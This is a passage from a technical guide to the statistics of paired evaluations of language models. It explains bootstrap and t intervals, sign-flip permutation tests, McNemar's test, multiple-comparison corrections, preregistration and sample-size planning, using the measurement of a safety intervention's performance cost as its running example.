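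Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, where the formula is quicker and gives nearly the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as the effect among attempts, where the number of tasks that both arms attempted changes from one resample to the next. The analyst recomputes the whole quantity in step 3.

The most damaging mistake is to resample runs as if each were a new task. Suppose the analyst pairs runs across the two arms by their order, first with first and so on, and then resamples the 50 pairs. The standard error now varies with the arbitrary order of the runs. It averages about 8.0 points, and the interval shrinks to about 6 to 38.

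This mistake gets worse with more runs. If each task had 50 runs per arm with the same success rates, the analyst would count 500 pairs and get a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval of about 17 to 27. But the evidence would still come from ten tasks that vary as much as before, so the correct standard error would still be 9.6 points.

Two mistakes can also cancel, which makes both hard to notice. Resampling the runs in each arm separately, without pairing or clustering, gives an estimate of 9.5 points here. Ignoring the pairs makes the estimate too large, and in this data set ignoring the clusters happens to make it too small by about the same amount.

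Some analysts add a second stage, resampling the runs within each drawn task. This counts prediction noise twice, because the task averages already include that noise, and would raise the standard error to about 11.5 points.

### Why intervals from few tasks are too narrow

Even the correct bootstrap gave a narrower interval than the t method, 36 points wide compared with 43.6. This is partly because its resamples vary around the observed average, which lies closer to these ten tasks than the true average does. This lowers the standard error from 9.6 to 9.1 points. The percentiles also don't account for uncertainty in the estimated spread, whereas the t multiplier does. Resampling also cannot produce a kind of task that the sample missed. If the safer arm does disastrously on one task in twenty, a sample of ten will contain no such task about 60% of the time.

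Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this problem by simulating evaluations with a known true accuracy and counting how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Coverage was worse with fewer questions. The clustered formula did not fix the problem in small samples, because it relies on having many clusters.

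Small samples can produce an interval of zero width. If a model gets all 20 questions right, for example, its scores have no spread, so both the formula and the bootstrap give a zero-width interval. The same happens to a paired difference if the two arms score equally on every task. For a single model's accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson intervals, which have a nonzero width even at 0% or 100%. A Wilson interval applies to a proportion, so it cannot be used directly on paired differences that range from −1 to +1.

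For about ten tasks, the t interval is the better default of the two calculated here. It assumes that the differences follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but ten differences are too few to check this properly. An evaluator should therefore not put much weight on a lower limit of 0.2 points.

### Why sharing a random seed is different from sharing tasks

Giving both arms the same random seed, as well as the same tasks, generally does not make them share sampling noise when the two models differ. Their answers soon diverge even when the random numbers match, and the server may use the random numbers in a different order for each arm. Wang calls fixing the seed "brittle" because it works only when the model is exactly the same.

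There are exceptions. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, deliberately made models share their randomness. Their sampler draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. If two models use the same numbers and assign similar probabilities, they will usually pick the same token. The gain follows the same rule as pairing by task:

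variance with separate randomness = variance with shared randomness + 2 × covariance of the two scores

The covariance here comes from sharing the random numbers. In a test on multiple-choice computer-science questions, comparing Llama models of one and three billion parameters to the same accuracy took 40% fewer samples when the models shared random numbers. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models. For very different models, the scores were essentially uncorrelated, so sharing made no difference.

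The two arms of a matched pair are often similar, so they might benefit from sampling with shared random draws. But both models must use the same vocabulary, and the evaluator must control the sampler. The multiple-choice answers were also only one letter long, so two answers could not diverge partway through. The method is much less promising for a security agent that writes thousands of tokens before it succeeds or fails.

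Sharing randomness doesn't change either arm's expected score, so it cannot bias a mean difference, but it can change a win rate. When an AI judge compared answers from an 8-bit model with those from the full-precision original, shared randomness produced 24% more ties. Sharing randomness also invalidates any calculation of prediction noise that adds the two arms' variances, as in the ten-task example, because adding them assumes independent answers.

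Unless the evaluator has set up such a sampler, run 1 in one arm is no more related to run 1 in the other arm than to run 4, so the analysis should ignore run numbers.

### Reading a published table

Published comparisons often give only two averages. For example, a forum author tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and a widely downloaded refusal-reduced derivative on MMLU. The official model scored 84.44% and the derivative 83.78%. Under the sign convention for a safety tax, the difference is −0.66 points because the version without the intervention did worse. The author wondered whether the alteration had slightly lowered performance or the difference was just noise.

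MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the derivative lost about 93 correct answers on balance. The unpaired standard error is

√((0.8444 × 0.1556 + 0.8378 × 0.1622) / 14,042) = 0.0044

or 0.44 points. The gap is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance alone would produce or exceed about 13% of the time. On the published figures, noise is a reasonable explanation.

A paired analysis could reach a different verdict from the same answers. Let g be the share of questions that only the official model got right, and h the share that only the derivative got right. The table fixes g − h at 0.0066 but gives no information about the flip rate, g + h. Wang shows that the variance of the paired difference is

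(g + h) − (g − h)²

The second term is tiny here, which leaves the flip-rate formula given earlier for quantised models.

| Answers that changed | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors | 95% interval for the derivative's loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 3.5 | 0.29 to 1.03 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 2.5 | 0.14 to 1.18 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 1.7 | −0.08 to 1.40 |
| 26.7% (unrelated answers) | 0.44 | 1.5 | −0.20 to 1.52 |

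A paired analysis would find a statistically significant loss if fewer than about 16% of answers changed. The last row assumes that whether one model answers a question correctly is independent of whether the other does, and it matches the unpaired result.

The flip rate between a model and its altered copy seems likely to be below 16%. According to Wang's rule of thumb, the variance of the paired difference between two typical models of accuracy *p* is about *p*(1 − *p*), which implies a flip rate of roughly 13% here and a gap of 2.1 standard errors. Two versions of one model should agree more than two typical models do, so the loss is probably real. Confirming it would require the question-by-question results or the flip rate calculated from them, which could be published in the same table.

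A significant result would still say little about safety training, since the alteration itself is the most likely cause of the loss.

### Software, and the errors it cannot see

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library for these calculations. The library takes a table with one row per question and model. It can compare two models with a paired test and a bootstrap interval, and a separate function resamples whole clusters. For a matched pair with repeated runs, the safest input to the paired comparison is one averaged score per task and arm.

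Chandrahas reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models but had to use unpaired tests because the individual answers were not public. Gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after a correction for testing all 36 pairs. Some of these gaps might have been significant in paired tests, which need the individual answers.

The intervals so far also treat the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge as fixed, which can understate the uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that allowed for such choices in two applications, rating the safety of answers and labelling political ideology. On the safety benchmark, differences in overall strictness between the three AI judges made up 43.8%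 of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers made up another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' prompt contributed less than 0.5%.

More data makes the problem worse, because extra comparisons narrow the interval around one judge's results. In a test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, Messing compared intervals based on one judge and one prompt with the average over all judges and prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, intervals meant to contain that average 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time.

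Some benchmarks report intervals that omit even the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The intervals on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, for example, reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. They clearly separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from the harness (the software through which a model issues commands), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

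A matched pair avoids part of this error because a judge's overall strictness largely cancels in the subtraction, so the 53–70% figure does not apply directly to a paired difference. Pairing does not remove bias towards one arm from the judge, prompt or harness. This bias can be large, as the effect of security-related wording on Li and colleagues' Java repairs showed. Resampling tasks under a single wording would not have revealed that effect. An evaluator who wants a result that holds beyond one prompt and one judge has to run both arms under several of each and report how much the difference varies between them.

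## Testing the difference with paired permutation tests

A confidence interval gives the range of losses compatible with the data, but evaluators often also want to know whether chance alone could explain the observed loss. The sign-flip permutation test estimates how often a mean paired difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if the safety intervention had no effect. It needs no formula for the standard error and does not assume that the differences are normally distributed.

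### The null hypothesis

Under the null hypothesis, the intervention changes nothing, so on every task both arms have the same chance of each possible score. In the preceding section's ten-task data, the arm without the intervention solved task 5 in four of its five runs, and the other arm solved it in one. Under the null hypothesis, the reverse result was just as likely, and it would have changed the paired difference from +0.6 to −0.6. The test therefore keeps the size of each task's difference and treats either sign as equally likely.

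This hypothesis is stricter than the hypothesis that the average loss is zero. Suppose an intervention lowers scores by one point on 19 of every 20 tasks and raises them by 19 points on the twentieth. The average loss is zero, but most samples of ten tasks will include none of the tasks that gain points. In those samples, every difference is a loss of one point, and the test gives a p-value of 0.002. The intervention did have an effect, but an evaluator who concluded that it lowers the average score would be wrong.

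A small p-value also doesn't identify what caused the difference. If one arm has a faulty chat template, the labels are no longer interchangeable, even when the safety intervention is harmless.

### Flipping the signs

The exact version of the test has five steps.

1. Average the runs within each task, separately for each arm.
2. Subtract to get one paired difference per task, and compute the mean difference.
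3. Give every difference a plus or minus sign, keeping its size, and recompute the mean.
4. Repeat step 3 for every possible pattern of signs.
5. Count the patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean, in either direction. Divide by the number of patterns to get the two-sided p-value.

In the ten-task data, two differences are zero, and flipping the sign of zero changes nothing. The other eight can form 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns. Three of them have a size of 20 points, three a size of 40 and two a size of 60. The observed mean is 22 points, and few patterns reach it:

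| Differences with a minus sign | Number of patterns | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +30 points |
| One of the 20-point differences | 3 | +26 points |
| Two of the 20-point differences | 3 | +22 points |
| One of the 40-point differences | 3 | +22 points |

These ten patterns have ten mirror images with means of −22 points or below. The p-value is therefore 20/256 = 0.078.

With 100 tasks there are about 10³⁰ patterns, too many to list, so the analyst draws some at random. The p-value is then

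p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random patterns and b is the number of those whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The added ones stand for the observed pattern, which is itself one of the possible patterns. On the ten-task data, 9,999 random patterns would typically give a b of about 781 and a p-value within 0.003 or so of the exact answer.

Many programs have used b/B instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, show that this makes false positives slightly too common and can produce a p-value of zero, which a full enumeration never does. In their genetics example, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 random permutations each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and no later correction for the number of tests could remove them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves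 that the formula with the added ones is exact if the random patterns are all different and exclude the observed one. If patterns can repeat, the formula gives a slightly larger p-value than necessary, which makes the test conservative.

When tasks come in clusters, the analyst should flip the signs of all the score differences in a cluster together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that configure software environments, does this for 14 families of related tasks, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sign patterns. In a comparison of two Gemini models, 24 patterns gave a result at least as extreme as the observed one, so p = 0.0015. In a comparison of the stronger Gemini model with Claude Sonnet 5, 9,728 patterns did, so p = 0.59.

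### Three p-values from the same data

The 95% t interval for the ten tasks is 0.2 to 43.8 points, which just excludes zero. The corresponding t test gives a p-value of 0.048. Comparing 36 successes in 50 runs with 25 in 50, ignoring which task each run came from, would give a p-value of about 0.02.

| Method | Main assumption | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip test on task averages | Labels are interchangeable within each task, and tasks are independent | 0.078 |
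| t test on task averages | Differences are independent and roughly bell-shaped | 0.048 |
| Test of two proportions on all runs | All 100 runs are independent | 0.02 |

The test on all runs has almost the same standard error as the t test, because the errors from ignoring the pairs and ignoring the clusters happen to cancel in these data. The loss is about 2.3 standard errors in both tests. The p-values differ because the t distribution accounts for the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from only ten tasks. The test on all runs gives a p-value of 0.02, which is wrong because the test treats the data as 100 independent observations.

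The p-values of 0.048 and 0.078 differ mostly because the mean can take only a small number of values. Twelve of the 20 extreme patterns tie exactly with the observed mean. Counting each tie as half would give a p-value of 0.055. The next larger mean is 26 points, with a p-value of 0.031, so differences of these sizes cannot produce a p-value between 0.031 and 0.078. The t test doesn't have these jumps because it assumes a continuous bell curve.

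With ten tasks and scores in steps of 20 points, the sign-flip result is safer because it doesn't depend on that curve. The data are best read as suggesting a loss without establishing one. Nothing important changes at exactly 0.05, and a p-value of 0.078 is not evidence that the loss is negligible, since the interval extends beyond 40 points.

### McNemar's exact test

If each arm attempts each task once and either succeeds or fails, every paired difference is +1, 0 or −1. Tasks on which both arms succeed or both fail have a difference of zero and drop out of the sign-flip test. If the intervention has no effect, each remaining task is equally likely to favour either arm, so the test compares the split between the arms with what fair coin tosses would produce. This is the exact version of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in approximate form in 1947.

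*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks. A repair method and its baseline both succeed on seven tasks and both fail on four. The repair method alone succeeds on eight, and the baseline alone on one. Accuracy differs by (8 − 1)/20 = 35 percentage points, but the test uses only the nine tasks on which the results differ. Under the null hypothesis, each of these is equally likely to favour either method, so there are 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes. The baseline succeeds alone on no tasks in one outcome and on exactly one task in nine, so ten outcomes are at least as favourable to the repair method as the observed one. Doubling this to count both directions gives a two-sided p-value of 20/512 = 0.039.

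McNemar's test detects only a net change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes a compressed model that lost 34 correct answers on 198 questions (17.17%) and gained 34 others. The p-value is 1, although about a third of the results changed.

### Losses that average accuracy missed

Kübler and colleagues applied McNemar's exact test to 17 altered or differently served versions of four models: Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Mistral Small 3.1. They compared each version with its full-precision original on six benchmarks totalling 25,282 questions. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they left out the mathematics benchmark, leaving 20,282 questions, because a parsing problem brought even the original's score close to zero. They used a one-sided test, which checks only for drops in accuracy.

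| Version | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss in accuracy | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same model run again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating-point weights | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit working memory | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and intermediate results | 485 | 362 | 0.61 points | 0.00001 |
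| Llama 70B, 8-bit working memory | 453 | 395 | 0.29 points | 0.025 |

The 0.61-point loss is the clearest example of what pairing adds. Quantisation reduced the model's accuracy from 57.15% to 56.55%. An unpaired comparison has a standard error of about 0.49 points and gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.11, so a reader comparing only the averages could reasonably attribute the drop to chance. But of the 847 questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the original model got 485 right. If each model were equally likely to be the correct one, the expected count would be about 424, with a standard deviation of 15. The observed count is more than four standard deviations above that.

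The two quantised 8B versions changed similar numbers of answers, but only one lost accuracy, which supports the team's objection to flip counts.

### Repeated runs are not separate pairs

McNemar's test fails when the analyst counts repeated runs of a task as separate pairs. Kübler and colleagues show this with an extreme case in which every repetition gives the same result. If one arm alone solves four tasks and the other alone solves one, the two-sided p-value is 0.375. If the analyst runs every task five times, the counts become 20 and 5, and the p-value falls to 0.004 even though the repetitions added no information.

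A subtler form of the error can occur with the ten-task data. To use McNemar's test on the 50 runs per arm, the analyst has to pair each run in one arm with a run in the other, and there is no basis for choosing the pairs. Some pairings give 13 wins to 2 and a p-value of 0.007, while others give 18 to 7 and a p-value of 0.043. Every pairing makes the loss look statistically significant, although testing the task averages gives a p-value of 0.078.

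Agent evaluations are especially prone to this mistake because they tend to have few tasks and several runs of each. David and Gervais paired individual runs by task and seed for McNemar's test, but they also ran a sign-flip test on task averages, which is the one to rely on.

Turning each average back into a win or a loss would make McNemar's test usable but discard the size of the differences. In the ten-task data, the arm without the intervention does better on six tasks and worse on two, which gives a p-value of 0.29. Kübler's team found a similar loss of sensitivity on TruthfulQA, where they scored answers by overlap with correct ones. A 4-bit model's average score fell from 59.22% to 55.26%. The sign-flip test on the scores gave p = 0.00001, compared with 0.023 when they recorded only which model scored higher.

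A few extreme tasks can dominate a mean, especially for measures such as cost. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) averages three runs per task and then uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for costs and token counts. This test replaces the size of each difference with its rank before considering the possible signs. On the ten-task data, it gives p = 0.055. It does not test the mean loss, so it suits a safety tax less well than the ordinary sign-flip test.

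### The smallest possible p-value

The most extreme result occurs when every non-zero difference has the same sign. Only that pattern and its mirror image are then as extreme as the observed one, so with k non-zero differences the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

2 / 2ᵏ

| Non-zero differences | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
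| 10 | 0.0020 |

With five tasks, the p-value can never get as low as 0.05, even if one arm solves all of them in every run and the other solves none. More runs help only if they turn a zero difference into a non-zero one. Tasks that both arms always fail don't count toward k, so a test set of 30 very hard tasks may have only four or five that do. For clustered data, k is the number of clusters with a non-zero total difference, so 200 repair tasks from five programs have the same limit as five tasks.

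The t test has no such limit, so five similar positive differences can produce a tiny p-value. That p-value would depend entirely on the assumption that the differences follow a bell curve, and five observations are too few to support that assumption.

Sampling B patterns at random also limits the p-value, which can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). Kübler's team compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a copy restricted to a context of 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000. They averaged 24 runs per question and found a 7-point loss. They reported a p-value of 0.00001, the smallest possible with 100,000 random patterns.

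### One-sided and two-sided tests

A one-sided test counts only the patterns in the direction the evaluator expected. In the ten-task data, this halves the p-value to 10/256 = 0.039, which is below 0.05. With five non-zero differences, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.031.

A two-sided test is the better default for matched pairs, even when looking for a safety tax, because safety interventions have raised scores in several studies, and a refusal-reduced derivative can do worse than the official model because the alteration damaged it. With a one-sided test for a loss, even a large gain would count as no evidence of an effect. Kübler's team had good reason to use one-sided tests, since they wanted only to detect damage from quantisation.

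Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the result is the worst option. An analyst who always tests in the direction of the observed difference will get false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

### Several benchmarks or pairs at once

If an evaluator tests four independent benchmarks and the intervention affects none of them, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

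The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on. An adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it or higher than 1. For example, with four invented benchmarks:

| Benchmark | p-value | Multiplier | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security repairs | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| Medical questions | 0.020 | 3 | 0.060 |
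| Mathematics | 0.025 | 2 | 0.060 |
| Translation | 0.400 | 1 | 0.400 |

Three benchmarks looked significant before the correction, and only one still does afterwards. Multiplying the p-value for mathematics gives 0.050, which the procedure raises to 0.060 to match the value above it.

The correction has to cover every test the analyst ran, including unreported ones. In his reanalysis of MMLU scores, Chandrahas highlighted eight gaps between neighbouring models but corrected for all 36 possible pairs. The five significant gaps range from 1.5 to 6.2 points, yet all have an adjusted p-value of 0.0036. That value equals 36/10,001, which suggests that he drew 10,000 random permutations and that all five gaps reached the smallest p-value this number allows. With only 500 permutations, the smallest adjusted p-value would have been 36/501 = 0.072, so no gap could have been significant.

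For the same reason, running many tests is a problem when each benchmark has few tasks. With four benchmarks, Holm's first step requires a p-value of 0.0125 or lower, which is possible only with at least eight non-zero differences on the benchmark being tested.

Holm's correction also weakens Kübler and colleagues' claim that their tests can confidently detect losses of 0.3 points. The claim rests on the 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit working memory, where p = 0.025. Six of the other 16 versions had smaller p-values, so the multiplier is 11 and the adjusted value is 0.28. A general claim about the smallest detectable loss should account for all 17 versions when it is based on the smallest loss that reached significance, although a customer considering only that version might not care about the others. The 0.61-point loss remains highly significant after the correction.

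An evaluator may want a single verdict across all benchmarks. Kübler's team used simulations to compare three ways to get one. Pooling all questions worked best when scores fell slightly on every benchmark. When scores fell on only one benchmark, the best method was to compare the largest standardised drop with the largest drop that chance would produce. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, performed between the other two.

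The choice of test can change the conclusion. For a version of Llama 8B with 8-bit weights, pooling gave p = 0.21, but the largest-drop test gave p = 0.014, mainly because GPQA had 17 losses and only 4 gains. The team flagged a model if any of the three tests gave a p-value below 0.05, which guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 15%.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Four defensible tests of the ten-task data gave two-sided p-values of 0.048, 0.055, 0.078 and 0.29. An analyst who tried all four and reported only the lowest would have a statistically significant loss, and readers could not know about the other three tests. Language model evaluations offer many such choices because repeating an analysis is easy. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that prompt variants, model settings and parsers multiply the possible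 comparisons. It recommends preregistering the analysis, including which tests the correction for multiple comparisons will cover.

For a matched pair, the analysis plan should specify one main outcome, such as the total effect, which scores refusals as zero. It should specify whether the unit is a task or a cluster of tasks, the number of runs per arm, the test, and whether the test is one-sided. It also needs rules for runs that crash or time out, because an analyst who has seen the scores could otherwise drop the unfavorable ones.

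The plan should also specify the number of tasks. Suppose an evaluator tests the difference after 50 tasks and, if it is not significant, adds another 50 and tests again. With a threshold of 0.05 each time, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8%.

One way to make the plan precise is to write the analysis code first and run it on invented scores. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) put predictions for every arm into the analysis script before generating any answers.

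A written plan can still be ambiguous. Singh audited published claims that compressed models were as good as their originals. His frozen plan included counting the claims that rested on too few questions to support a margin of two percentage points, but it also mentioned using a claim's own margin if it had one. Singh at first treated the largest loss each source reported as that margin, which raised the count from one to five. After another ruling the count was four, and that figure was public for ten days. He then withdrew the interpretation because none of the sources had stated a margin, and the count returned to one of the 11 claims he could assess.

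Singh's plan made the mistake visible, though it did not prevent it, because each change is a dated amendment that records whether he had already seen the results. An evaluator can handle unexpected problems in the same way, by leaving the original plan intact, explaining the change and reporting the result under both versions. Analyses that the evaluator thinks of only after seeing the data are still worth reporting, provided that the report labels them as exploratory and the evaluator tests whatever they suggest on a new set of tasks.

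## How many tasks and runs are enough

An analysis plan has to set the number of tasks and runs before the evaluation starts. Both depend on the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true performance loss that the design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. Miller gives a formula that links the three for a paired comparison.

### The sample-size formula

The number of tasks required is

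n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²

- n is the number of independent tasks.
- δ is the minimum detectable effect, written as a fraction, so 3 percentage points is 0.03.
- α is the accepted chance of a false positive, usually 5%. β is the accepted chance of missing a true difference of size δ, usually 20%. The power of the design is 1 − β.
- z(α/2) and z(β) are the values that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability α/2 and β. For the usual choices they are 1.96 and 0.84.
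- ω² is the variance of the true paired difference from task to task. It would remain even after unlimited runs.
- σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances between runs of the same task in each arm, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of runs per task.

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true loss were exactly that large, half of all results would fall below the threshold by chance. For 80% of results to exceed the threshold, the true loss must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 times the standard error of the mean paired difference.

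In Miller's example, run-to-run variance is zero and ω² is 1/9. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes

2.8² × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969 questions

Miller's value of 1/9 doesn't follow from his assumptions. He assumes two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives 1/12. Pairing would then remove half of the variance, not the third that he states, and 727 questions would be enough (using the unrounded multiplier, 2.8016). A correlation of one third does give 1/9, so the figure still works as an illustration.

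His other example adds a run-to-run variance of 1/6 in each arm. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

### A test with 30 tasks

Agent evaluations are often much smaller than this. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes one comparison of coding agents that used samples of 30 tasks with three attempts at each. The table gives the minimum detectable effect for 30 tasks, using Miller's value of 1/6 for the run-to-run variance in each arm. The middle column also uses his value for ω², while the right-hand column assumes an intervention with a more uniform effect.

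| Runs per task in each arm | Effect varies widely between tasks (ω² = 1/9) | Effect varies little between tasks (ω² = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 points | 30 points |
| 5 | 22 points | 14 points |
| 20 | 18 points | 8 points |
| Unlimited | 17 points | 5 points |

(Allowing for a standard error estimated from only 30 tasks would raise each figure by about 3%.)

With Miller's variances, running each of the 30 tasks five times could reveal a loss as large as s1.1-32B's 31 points after DirectRefusal training. It would usually miss the 7-point loss after SafeChain, however many more runs were added. More runs give a better estimate of the effect on those 30 tasks, but they don't show whether other tasks would have given a different average. Lowering the detectable loss from 34 points to 17 would take either an unlimited number of runs on the 30 tasks or a single run on each of 120 tasks.

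### When extra runs still pay

An ω² of 1/9 means that the true effect varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 33 points, which is a lot for two versions of one model. Extra runs help much more when the effect is more uniform. In the right-hand column, going from one run to 20 cuts the minimum detectable effect from 30 points to 8.

Wang found such a case when comparing two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from variation between repeated answers to the same task. Wang calculated that averaging 36 answers per task, instead of using one, would let an evaluator detect effects about a quarter as large.

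Extra runs are worth buying while (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K is large compared with ω². Cost matters too, because writing and checking a new task is usually more expensive than repeating an old one. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is

K = √( (σ₁² + σ₂²)/ω² × cost of a new task / cost of one run in both arms )

If a new task costs as much as twelve such pairs of runs, this gives K = 6 for the middle column and K = 20 for the right-hand column. If a benchmark already has unused tasks, adding one requires only the runs, so the evaluator should use every available task before repeating any.

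A pilot study can provide the variances. In the ten-task data from the earlier sections, ω² is about 0.033 and the two run-to-run variances add up to 0.30. With these values, the formula gives 73 tasks with five runs each, or 262 tasks with one run each, to detect a 10-point loss. Ten tasks give only a crude estimate of ω², so it is wise to repeat the calculation with a value two or three times as large.

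### Related tasks count for less

The formula counts independent tasks. When tasks share a source, such as a template or a software project, the evaluator should multiply n by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the correlation between scores on tasks from the same source.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this correction on real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten problems per template and ρ estimated at 0.74 from pilot data, the design effect was 1 + 9 × 0.74 ≈ 7.7, so the 100 problems were equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

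Sharing a software project matters less than sharing a template. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu estimated that 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. From the public results of ten earlier submissions, he predicted the typical increase in standard deviation for 119 others to within 3%. His figures are for single scores. A matched-pair comparison needs the ρ of the paired differences, which is probably lower because subtraction removes difficulty that both arms share.

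### How much scores vary between runs

Several recent studies have measured run-to-run variation. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran reasoning models repeatedly on mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two sets of agent software at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, or 60,000 attempts in total.

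The last column of the table is the squared standard deviation multiplied by the number of tasks, which estimates σ² for one arm.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model | Standard deviation of one run's score | Implied σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 30 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | 4.8 points | 0.07 |
| AMC'23 | 40 | Same | 3.9 points | 0.06 |
| MATH500 | 500 | Same | 0.3 points (three runs only) | 0.005 |
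| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 agent configurations | 0.7 to 1.8 points, median 1.5 | 0.02 to 0.16, median 0.11 |

Miller's illustrative 1/6, or 0.17, is therefore slightly above the top of the measured range. Using 0.11 instead would lower the minimum detectable effect for 30 tasks and one run from 34 to 30 points, which is still very large.

Scores vary so much between identical runs that comparing one run per arm can be misleading. On AIME'24, two single runs of the same model would differ by more than 13 points about one time in 20. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks of this size. On SWE-bench Verified, the best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate this variation, as Yuan and colleagues also found on AIME'24.

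Much of the variation comes from tasks that an agent solves only sometimes. One of Bjarnason's agents had an average success rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so it solved about 37% of the tasks in some attempts but not others.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per arm, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These numbers apply to a fixed set of 500 tasks, which amounts to setting ω² to zero. For a claim about software repair in general, the minimum detectable effect with 500 tasks would be 4.2 points if ω² were 1/9, or 1.3 points if it were 0.01, even with unlimited runs.

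Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran a single task many times. An agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was how accurately the program ranked late flights above punctual ones in data the agent never saw. The main study ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107) was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages (0.0095). When the researchers compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28–44% of the time. They estimate that telling agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Because the study covers only one task, it cannot show which agent would do better on another.

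Partial scores can vary even more between runs. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use business software, one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a different model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. The paper concludes that reporting a single run can be highly misleading.

A comparison with one run per task can still be useful. If the attempts at different tasks are independent, the spread of the paired differences already includes run-to-run variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating coding agents, is too strict for this case when it argues that a test on two observed runs could not establish that the methods behind them differed. The warning does apply when something affects a whole run at once, such as a slow server or a change to a hosted model, because the results for all tasks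 in that arm then shift together.

### Intervals for small test sets

The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is reliable only if scores roughly follow a bell curve and the standard error is accurate. Neither condition holds for a small test set when scores are near 0% or 100%. Scores can't go past the limit, so their distribution is lopsided. The estimated standard error also shrinks as the observed score approaches the limit, so a run that happens to score closer to the limit looks more precise than an ordinary one.

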